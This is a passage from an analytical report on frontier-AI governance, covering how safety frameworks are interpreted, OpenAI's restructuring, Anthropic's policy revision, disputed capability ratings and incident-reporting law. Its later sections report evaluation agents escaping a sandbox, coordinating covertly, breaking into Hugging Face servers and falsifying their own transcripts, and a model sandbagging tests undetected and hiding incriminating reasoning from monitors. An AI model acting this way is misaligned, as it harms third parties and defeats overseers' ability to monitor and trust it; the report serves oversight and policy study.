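The rule "refer when harm is credible and imminent" raises the same difficulty. If a boxer tells ChatGPT that they will put their opponent in hospital in Saturday's title fight, the harm is credible and imminent, but no sensible reviewer would call the police. The reviewer doesn't need a written exception for sport, because the rule exists to prevent crimes.

Asking about purpose can also bring in a case that the wording leaves out, such as the user with a believable plan for an attack in June. If the company included "imminent" to screen out vague threats that people soon forget, a detailed plan for June is what it wanted reviewers to catch. But if it included the word to protect users' privacy for as long as possible, the reviewer should keep watching the account and wait. The reviewer then has to argue about the company's aim instead of the meaning of a word,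 which helps only if the company has stated that aim.

### Agreeing on the aim or on the case

A stated aim may not produce agreement. Cass Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007) describes how people can accept an abstract formula, such as freedom of speech, while disagreeing about much else. In a passage that the Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) quotes, Sunstein gives the example of people who know murder is wrong but disagree about abortion.

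Two directors of an AI company may both want AI to benefit humanity. One would release a model that finds software flaws so that defenders can fix them, while the other would withhold it because attackers would use it too. Reminding them of their shared aim won't settle their disagreement, since each already thinks that aim supports their side.

People can also agree on a case without agreeing on the reasons. Suppose a committee of five votes unanimously to delay releasing a model, three members because thieves might steal it and two because criminals might misuse it. When the company improves its security, the three will want to release the model and the two won't. If the committee recorded only its vote, the split may surprise its members.

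Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, nevertheless thought that well-functioning legal systems often rely on such shallow agreements. People who disagree about an abstraction may be able to settle a more specific question. The two directors might never agree on whether openness or caution serves humanity better, but they might agree to give the model to 200 security firms for a month.

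### Missions with legal force

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The company began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later added a for-profit subsidiary. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit still controls it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change and secured conditions before allowing it.

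Delaware law normally requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of other people it affects. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) instead requires the board of OpenAI's public benefit corporation to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues". OpenAI agreed to put this rule in the corporation's certificate of incorporation, and it also applies to the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee.

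Suppose delaying a model would cost OpenAI $2 billion and slightly reduce the chance of a serious cyberattack. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the money against the risk, but OpenAI's directors are not allowed to consider the shareholders' loss. They can still consider what patients or scientists would lose by waiting, because those losses affect whether AI benefits humanity.

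The California Attorney General also obtained conditions on who applies the mission. The safety committee gets an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, which is stronger than the power of review in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The committee can halt a release even if the model is within the framework's risk thresholds. The nonprofit must give the state 21 days' notice before consenting to a change in the company's mission, and either side can take a dispute to a court in San Francisco.

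Nine of the 11 directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also sit on the company's board, so they have to put the mission first in one role and usually weigh it against profit in the other. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) announced that OpenAI would have a year to ensure that at least two nonprofit directors, including the safety committee's chair, were not on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a page by critics of the company, notes that OpenAI met this condition in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety.

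There is some evidence that the committee uses its power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticised the restructuring, quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter. He said the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed, that its requests for more information had held up models at other times, and that nobody had pushed back. The public doesn't know why the committee asked for the delays, so it can't tell how the mission affected them.

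The coalition also points out that OpenAI has never publicly explained what counts as a safety and security issue. For instance, cutting the price of a risky model could be classified as a commercial decision, or as a safety decision because many more people would then use it. Whoever classifies the decision determines whether shareholders' interests may count.

A court may not settle these questions soon. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed the Hugging Face breach on a culture that put growth ahead of safety. But the International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state based its claims on unfair competition and public nuisance. A judge could probably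 decide both claims without ruling on whether the directors had considered only the mission.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI's for-profit transition* (2025). That legal form by itself lets directors weigh shareholders' interests even in safety decisions. OpenAI's arrangement limits the reasons its directors may use, while Anthropic's lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares, appoint most of the directors.

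### Why Anthropic withdrew its promise

When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, it kept the purpose of reducing catastrophic risk but no longer promised to stop if it couldn't make its own models safe enough. According to GovAI, the company had previously described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without "measures that will keep risks below acceptable levels".

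Its main argument was that the danger depends on what every leading developer does. If the most careful company pauses while its rivals keep going, the companies that worry least about safety set the pace. The careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models, and it probably loses some of its influence over governments and the rest of the industry. Its pause may therefore leave the world in more danger than if it had continued, even if its next model would have been risky.

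Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives practical reasons as well. The company found it much harder than expected to tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't make a strong case that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. A company that paused on this evidence would struggle to persuade anyone else to join it.

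Some of the strongest safeguards may also be more than any single company can put in place. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research organisation, describes the security needed to stop top-priority operations by the most capable hacking organisations as "currently not possible".

The old promise could also distort the classifications. If finding that a model has crossed a threshold might force the company to pause, the people who decide have a strong incentive not to make that finding. The change reduces that incentive. GovAI lists this among the justifications for the change, and it is probably the most persuasive one for anybody who wants honest classifications.

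Anthropic could have technically kept the promise by defining its future safeguards loosely enough to comply easily. It rejected this option because it would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. Like Fuller, Anthropic argued from purpose, but it used the argument to justify rewriting the rule in public instead of reinterpreting it in private.

The case for continuing depends on how others would respond to a pause. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if the careful company continues and 12 per cent if it pauses alone. Its pause might, however, persuade governments and rivals to slow down as well, which would reduce the chance to 4 per cent. If *q* is the probability that they do, pausing is safer whenever:

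4 × *q* + 12 × (1 − *q*) < 10

This is true when *q* is above one in four. Two people could want equally badly to prevent a catastrophe, agree on all the other numbers, and still disagree about pausing because one puts *q* at 5 per cent and the other at 40. Anthropic had reason to think *q* was low, since governments were prioritising competitiveness and growth. GovAI thought a pause would have been a credible sign of serious danger and could have prompted others to act. Nobody has tried such a pause, and *q* can't be worked out from the company's purpose.

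### People who relied on the promise

Even if Anthropic was right about the consequences, it had made a promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. For example, an engineer might have joined Anthropic because they believed it would stop if its models became too dangerous.

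Such an engineer would have known that competition might one day make stopping look foolish, and that was the reason for the promise. A company racing against others will probably find reasons to continue, and the most predictable is that its rivals won't stop. If the company can drop the promise for that reason, the promise protects people only when they hardly need it.

One reply is that the promise was always conditional. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the second version, which went much further, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. A close reader of that version could have seen that Anthropic might not pause alone.

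But the exception was in a footnote. GovAI concluded that Anthropic had given the impression of a binding commitment and had failed to correct it. That weakens the reply a good deal, because a company that knows people have misunderstood its promise, and benefits from that, shares responsibility for the misunderstanding.

Another reply is that openly changing the promise was better than the alternatives. If Anthropic had honoured the promise, it would have fallen behind. If it had kept the promise but used the exception, it would have been tempted to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. GovAI had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and it preferred an open change to either course, although its first reaction had been negative. Anthropic also left its existing safeguards in place and announced the change before reaching the levels that would have required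 the most difficult new ones.

This is a good defence of changing the policy openly, but it doesn't help the engineer much, because she can't go back and choose a different job. The broken expectation may also harm Anthropic's own aim. To slow down together, developers would have to trust each other's promises, and people now have a reason to trust Anthropic's a little less. GovAI added that if the real problem is collective action, then by its own argument Anthropic must push harder for regulation than it has.

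### The argument from other companies' risks

OpenAI's exception, the marginal-risk rule described earlier, is section 4.3 in the main text of its Preparedness Framework. The rule applies only after a rival has acted carelessly, while Anthropic's argument relies on a forecast of what rivals would do.

In another way, OpenAI's test is easier to meet. Anthropic argued that stopping could make the world less safe. OpenAI only has to find that weaker safeguards would not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk, which a company could do without showing that anyone would be safer.

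Whether the risk increases depends partly on who the safeguards stop. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 90 per cent of people seeking help with an attack, and a rival's block 40 per cent. OpenAI considers lowering its figure to 41 per cent, which would still be more protective than the rival's. If the people the rival blocks are the least skilled, OpenAI would block them both before and after the change, and the other 60 per cent would get help from the rival in either case.

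But if an attacker's chances with one model don't depend on whether they succeed with the other, trying both helps a lot. Before the change, 36 per cent of attackers would fail with both models (0.4 × 0.9), so 64 per cent would get help from at least one. Afterwards, only about 16 per cent would fail with both, and 84 per cent would get help. A company should therefore test the claim that "they could get it elsewhere" by checking whether the people it blocks succeed on the rival's model.

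OpenAI can weigh a similar consideration without invoking section 4.3. Under the framework, its advisory group must consider the "baseline risk" from other developers' models when judging whether safeguards are good enough for an ordinary release. That passage doesn't require a public announcement, so an adviser could give a rival's carelessness some weight in the initial judgment without OpenAI having to say that it had relaxed anything. OpenAI may close this gap when it rewrites the framework.

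### When purpose narrows a decision

A shared purpose narrows a decision most clearly by excluding some reasons. A director of OpenAI must not vote to release a dangerous model because a delay would hurt the share price. Similarly, if a company refers users to the police to prevent violence, a reviewer must not withhold a referral to avoid bad publicity. If the only reason for an option is an excluded one, the purpose settles the case against that option.

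People can still restate an excluded reason as a way of serving the mission. Selling models pays for research, so a director could argue, perhaps sincerely, that higher revenue helps OpenAI build AI that benefits everyone. Anthropic makes a similar argument for staying competitive, that commercial success is a means of making AI safer. This argument may sometimes be right, but a company can make it in nearly every case. Decision-makers who rely on it should have to say how much revenue they need, what they will spend it on and why a delay of three months would prevent that.

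A mission as broad as OpenAI's can also support opposite answers. According to the Los Angeles Times, Sam Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, once wrote that its first commitment was to build AI "in service of humanity". They concluded that the future is safer if power is widely distributed. They compared AI to cars, which society made safer with better roads and seat belt laws without stopping people from driving. Kolter's committee has the same mission but asked for delays. Both positions are reasonable readings of "benefits all of humanity", so a director choosing between them needs evidence about the particular model.

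The mission constrains the arbiter even less if the arbiter alone decides what it requires. Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that their models won't cause certain catastrophes. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic would presumably judge the strength of its own argument, and asked whether people would trust every other developer to do the same. OpenAI's directors are in a similar position when they interpret the mission, although California can at least question them and go to court over the memorandum.

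Decision-makers can make a purpose more demanding by saying in advance what it would require them to give up. OpenAI's Charter, which the California Attorney General required the new company to publish, does this. It says that if a project that shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. The directors would still have to decide whether a rival was close enough and careful enough, and they would have strong commercial reasons to say no. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stands by the commitment and explain how it has prepared to carry it out.

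## Three disputed model classifications

In 2026 critics disputed three classifications that Anthropic and OpenAI made under their safety frameworks. In February, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating AI research, and OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cybersecurity. In July and August, OpenAI faced the question of whether one of its models had Critical cyber capabilities, which its framework treated as a reason to halt the model's development.

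### Claude Opus 4.6 and the staff survey

Anthropic's policy at the time set a threshold, AI R&D-4, for models that could do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

The company had hoped to rule it out with tests. In one, the model had to speed up a kernel, a small program that does a core calculation on an AI chip. According to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, an online critique, the threshold was a 100-fold speed-up, and Anthropic associated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental scaffold (a scaffold is the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). *Claude Opus 4.6*, an online summary, reports that it achieved 190-fold with the standard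 scaffold. The summary gives 399-fold for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview.

The test could still distinguish a stronger model from a weaker one. But both models scored above 100, so it couldn't rule out that either had reached the threshold. Scaffold choice also mattered slightly more than model choice, since Opus 4.6 with the experimental scaffold beat Mythos Preview with the standard one.

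Tests like this are informative mainly when a model fails. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has reached the threshold. Of the models that have reached it, 99 per cent would pass the test, but so would 90 per cent of strong models that have not. A failure would lower the chance to about 1 per cent, while a pass would raise it only to about 11 per cent.

By February, Opus 4.6 had scored too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to be useful. As METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains, Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

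Staff who use a model every day may know things about it that a benchmark doesn't measure, such as whether the model notices that an experiment is pointless. But 16 people is a small sample. If one employee in ten thought the model had reached the threshold, a random sample of 16 would miss all of them about 19 per cent of the time. The respondents also worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

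Anthropic also used the survey's result to argue that there was very little risk from Opus 4.6 automating any kind of research and development, because the model could not easily replace entry-level researchers. If the staff were wrong about the model's abilities, this argument would lose its main support too.

Critics objected more to the method than to the result. In *Claude Opus 4.6: System Card Part 1*, Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic could release the model with its existing safeguards, but wrote that "the system for that has broken down". Mowshowitz also thought every other company's system was worse.

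Anthropic had partly prepared for this problem by promising to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to rely on "difficult and subjective assessments" of capability. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 covers harm caused largely by the model's own actions and excludes harm that people intend. It puts the overall risk at "very low but not negligible".

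These reports had to meet the standard for AI R&D-4, so Anthropic met part of the higher threshold's requirements without finding that the model had reached that threshold. That made the rating matter less, which is sensible when nobody can measure the ability in question. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic did not add the other safeguards for that level, so whether the model needed them still depended on the survey.

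The failure here was in the tests, which could no longer separate models that had reached the threshold from models that had not. Companies can replace such tests with harder ones, at least for a while. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test made from 41 real bugs in the company's research experiments that had each taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78 per cent, below the level that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability in AI self-improvement, so the test could still count as evidence that the model had not reached High capability.

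### Precautionary classification

In February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but could not rule it out.

OpenAI had studied past cyber incidents that did severe harm and concluded that each required attackers to find advanced flaws, automate an attack from start to finish, and work consistently enough to do large-scale damage or avoid discovery. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's tests for all three skills. It completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had judged not consistent enough to be rated High. On the consistency test, though, the new model scored 90 per cent and the old one 87, a difference of about one challenge out of 34.

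OpenAI treated passing all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. Irregular, an outside security lab, also gave GPT-5.3-Codex a set of multi-stage attacks to plan and carry out, and it solved none of them. (Astra later solved nine out of ten.) GPT-5.3-Codex may therefore have been below the High threshold when OpenAI applied the safeguards.

Acting on weak evidence can still be the right decision, as with flags, if a missed danger would do much more harm than an unnecessary precaution. A company that waited for proof would also leave a dangerous model unprotected while it gathered that proof.

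OpenAI's scoring is similarly cautious. Models often refuse dangerous questions, which can make them look less capable than they are, so OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers. On one biology test, Astra scored 63 per cent without this adjustment and 90 per cent with it, so only the adjusted score crossed the 80 per cent threshold.

Precautionary classifications become less informative as tests become too easy for new models, because a company then can't show that any new model is below a threshold. OpenAI treated Astra as High for biology, as it had GPT-5.3-Codex, after Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of four tests. OpenAI thinks two of those three tests may have become too easy, and says laboratory studies might eventually change its conclusion.

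The public may also miss the qualification. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", while OpenAI's post said the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks.

### "In conjunction with"

OpenAI accepted that even a precautionary High rating activated "the associated safeguards". The argument that followed was about which safeguards those were.

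The Midas Project, the watchdog group behind the February complaint, said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the required safeguards against misalignment. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages their work or hides its abilities. OpenAI replied that a model needs them only if it has High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The company also called its own wording ambiguous.

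OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a sequence of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack. The disputed phrase comes from a table of thresholds, risks and safeguards. The row for High cybersecurity reads roughly as follows.

| Capability threshold | Associated risk | Safeguard guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations | More and larger cyberattacks. "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that could bypass OpenAI's controls could also stop the company from tracking other risks | Security controls; safeguards against misuse, for external deployment; safeguards against misalignment, for large-scale internal deployment; support for cyberdefence |

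The condition about autonomy is in the risk column. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment whenever the company deploys such a model internally on a large scale, and doesn't mention autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said of the relevant documents, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

OpenAI's reading has some support in the rest of the framework. Staff are supposed to choose safeguards by first identifying plausible ways a risk could arise in a particular deployment. A model that loses track of what it is doing after an hour can't plausibly run a long secret campaign against its developers. Someone who interpreted the table by its purpose, as Fuller recommended, could reasonably conclude that such a model doesn't need the safeguards.

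A second table also supports OpenAI's position. It lists abilities that the company is still studying, with a "potential response" to each. For long-range autonomy, the response is to require a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category. Because this row is about autonomy, it most naturally means that a model needs the report when it has both long-range autonomy and a High or Critical rating. Without the row's heading, the instruction would apply to every High model, including one rated High only for biology.

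But the second table already covers a model that combines autonomy with High cyber capability. If the first table required misalignment safeguards only for the same combination, it would add very little. The tables fit together better on the Midas Project's reading, in which the first requires the safeguards for every model with High cyber capability, and the second extends a similar requirement to other dangerous models if they are also autonomous.

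The framework's appendix is harder still to reconcile with OpenAI's position. It lists claims that could establish that the safeguards against misalignment are good enough, and the first is that the model lacks autonomous capability. This claim would have almost no use if the safeguards applied only to autonomous models. It makes sense if OpenAI has to satisfy the requirement for every High cyber model and can do so by showing that the model is not autonomous. (The appendix describes its examples as illustrative, so this is strong evidence of what the text means but not proof.)

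In practice, the two readings differ mainly in whether OpenAI had to prove that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. Under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI had to prove this or protect against misalignment in some other way, whereas under its own reading it could go ahead as long as it had found no such autonomy.

OpenAI would have struggled to meet the stricter requirement. It acknowledged in its system card that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. A spokesperson said that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. OpenAI also wrote in the card that its monitoring of internal use would not have been adequate for a safeguards report, because the monitoring did not prevent harm.

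OpenAI was therefore cautious about only one of the two abilities. It treated the cyber capability as present because it couldn't rule it out, but treated the autonomy as absent for lack of evidence, even though some evidence existed. The card describes signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the simulated attacks, and US government testers saw the model keep making progress after tens of hours of analysis. However, the model had failed all of Irregular's multi-stage attacks.

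The Midas Project's reading fits the text better, although OpenAI's may be the intended one. Drafting mistakes are normal in a document like this. The more serious problem is that OpenAI noticed the ambiguity only "recently", resolved it in its own favour and announced this in a note published with the model.

Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which gives drafters a reason to write clearly. A company could adopt a similar rule for its safety framework and follow the stricter reading of any unclear passage until it publicly amended the text. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to limit internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex or build the safeguards first.

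The same question came up again after OpenAI's models, which had reportedly worked independently for days, broke into Hugging Face in July. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said that the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were. In September, OpenAI said that its framework required safeguards for Astra's internal deployment because of the model's cyber capabilities and "ability to act autonomously", so the company was apparently still applying its two-part test.

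### Had OpenAI already reached Critical?

Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported on 25 July that the break-in had also led several experts to think the models involved had reached Critical, OpenAI's highest cyber rating. The models had used a previously unknown flaw and worked without human direction. Johnston said "a plain reading" of the framework would make them Critical.

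Johnston also saw how OpenAI might disagree. One route to Critical requires attacks on flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used in July were severe enough. OpenAI might, for example, want to see a model gain control of the core of an operating system.

The break-in seems to fit the other route better, a new kind of attack on a hardened target, which doesn't depend on severity levels. But someone would have to decide whether Hugging Face's systems were hardened and whether the strategy was new. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary on the 2025 version, had called the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and said the Critical one sounded "extremely high".

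OpenAI did not tell Fortune whether the models were Critical. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. On 7 August, OpenAI said it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the break-in, High. It gave no rating for the other model, which was unreleased and more capable. It later called Astra the first model it was designating Critical, which implied that the unreleased model had never received that rating.

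The evidence about Astra was stronger, though not complete. OpenAI's experts gave the model a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, but were not allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a browser, but the experts found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to make the attack work on the official release. It also built a working attack on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

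Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

The severity route to Critical requires success against "many" hardened systems, while OpenAI's experts described attacks on two. OpenAI seems to have interpreted the threshold broadly enough to include Astra, which was the cautious choice. But the critics could fairly ask why a similarly broad interpretation did not cover the unreleased model in July. A single break-in may be weaker evidence than weeks of controlled tests, but OpenAI could still have said it was unable to rule out Critical, as it did with Astra.

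### The promise to halt

The 7 August announcement that Astra might be Critical did not mention OpenAI's promise in the framework to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would "slow down" the model's development until it had the right safeguards.

The company's posts describe several overlapping pauses.

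| When | What OpenAI paused | What continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the July break-in | Frontier models in research clusters, if they could run code or use tools with internet access | Individual projects, once OpenAI had secured them |
| For two weeks | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Other research and customer products |
| From 7 August | Internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements | Work on Astra that met them |
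| As of 18 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run and many Astra projects | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| From 28 August | Some smaller experimental runs | The large run |

The two-week pause attracted the most attention. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, called it the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development in response to safety concerns. OpenAI said its wider security work had delayed frontier research.

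It is less clear whether this pause was the halt that the framework required. OpenAI first linked the pause to both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra. In a post on 1 September, it said the pause followed the break-in and affected some frontier training, including some of Astra's. Neither post gives exact dates for the pause. OpenAI never announced that it had stopped developing Astra altogether.

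OpenAI could argue that the promise never took effect. On 7 August it knew only that Astra might be Critical. By the time it confirmed the rating on 1 September, it had also concluded that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release, so it no longer had any reason to halt.

That argument is hard to reconcile with the decision about GPT-5.3-Codex. In February, OpenAI activated the safeguards for High because it could not rule out that the model had reached High. If it had applied the same standard to Critical, it would have halted Astra's development in August while it investigated. The framework also calls for extra safeguards during the development of models "forecasted to reach" Critical, so OpenAI did not have to wait for confirmation before acting.

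A better defence for OpenAI is that its promise requires a halt only until it has "specified" adequate safeguards, which is easier than building and testing them. The announcement on 7 August listed isolated test environments, restricted network access, encryption and extra monitoring. If that list counted as a specification, OpenAI could have ended the halt on the day it began.

This defence shows how weak the promise is. The framework lists security controls for High models over nearly two pages but has no equivalent list for Critical models, so OpenAI's leaders could accept the classification and still choose how much of a burden it would place on the company.

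A literal halt might have been worse for safety. OpenAI used the smaller training runs to study the model's behaviour and check its new safeguards, and it prioritised safety and alignment projects when it moved work to more secure systems. It also tested its models on the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the break-in. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did.

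These results don't settle whether the safeguards were sufficient. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable. Two findings also make monitoring, one of the safeguards OpenAI relied on, less dependable. Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the company's monitors read, and it succeeded when OpenAI instructed it to do badly on tests without being noticed.

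OpenAI could make its next promise firmer by publishing a Critical standard for biology and for AI self-improvement before a model reaches either threshold. It could also require its board's safety committee to approve any restart of training. For Astra's release, the advisory group recommended accepting the safeguards and Leadership made the decision. If the committee also had to agree, a chief executive eager to resume training could not do so just by declaring that the company had met its own standard.

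## When an event counts as an incident

OpenAI studied Astra for weeks before confirming the model's rating. People deciding whether an event counts as an incident often have less time, because something has already gone wrong and they may face a legal deadline.

### What the laws count

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers frontier models, meaning broadly capable models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI policy documents, any of the following is a "critical safety incident":

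- **Stolen or altered weights:** someone gains access to, changes or copies a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophic harm:** harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

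A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

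New York's RAISE Act has the same four categories. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The reporting rule takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU's AI Act uses a broader term, "serious incident", for an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death is enough, and illegal discrimination by a hiring tool could also qualify.

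Article 73 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities but not to the public, as *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) points out. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets specific deadlines for these reports and adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list of reportable incidents.

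| Rule | What starts the clock | Time to report |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Discovering the critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Determining that one has occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Becoming aware of the serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
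| EU code of practice | Becoming aware that the company's model was involved | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |

Both states also set a shorter deadline for emergencies. If a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours of learning of the risk.

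### Who starts the clock

Every deadline in the table depends on what the company knows or believes. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers "the critical safety incident", so a company still debating whether an event meets the definition could argue that the 15 days haven't begun. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes California's rule as requiring a report only when an incident has definitively taken place.

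New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) closes much of this gap by allowing the 72 hours to start before the company has decided anything, if it has learned enough to support a reasonable belief. A court could later find that the facts were sufficient even if the company's staff were still arguing about them.

But neither state's reporting deadline starts until the developer learns the facts, and a developer with poor monitoring may learn them late. Both states must also accept incident reports from the public, but officials have to review developers' reports and can choose whether to review anyone else's. An outsider without the developer's records may also struggle to answer the reporting form's question about why the event qualifies.

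### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in of July 2026 is a good case for testing these definitions because OpenAI and outside investigators have published a lot about it. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some may have had no solution.

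Agents stuck on these tasks began leaving one another messages in a service that OpenAI provided only for installing software. They also used it to reach the internet. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how, between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took credentials, private code and a limited amount of other data.

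OpenAI asked METR to investigate the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

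In July, OpenAI had said that the models broke in to steal the test's answers, but METR found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of setting up the board. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they believed it would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not do this, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

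Because of this belief, the agents researched ways to alter or delete their own transcripts. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified passages, all of them small.

METR accepted no payment, although it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR reported that the company had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted in the text. METR stood by its findings but acknowledged two weaknesses. It had relied heavily on "often-unreliable AI agents" to analyse the transcripts, and its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators had influenced some judgement calls in the drafting.

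The investigation is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it can't be used to judge how OpenAI classified the event because the agreed scope excluded the company's response.

### Applying California's definition

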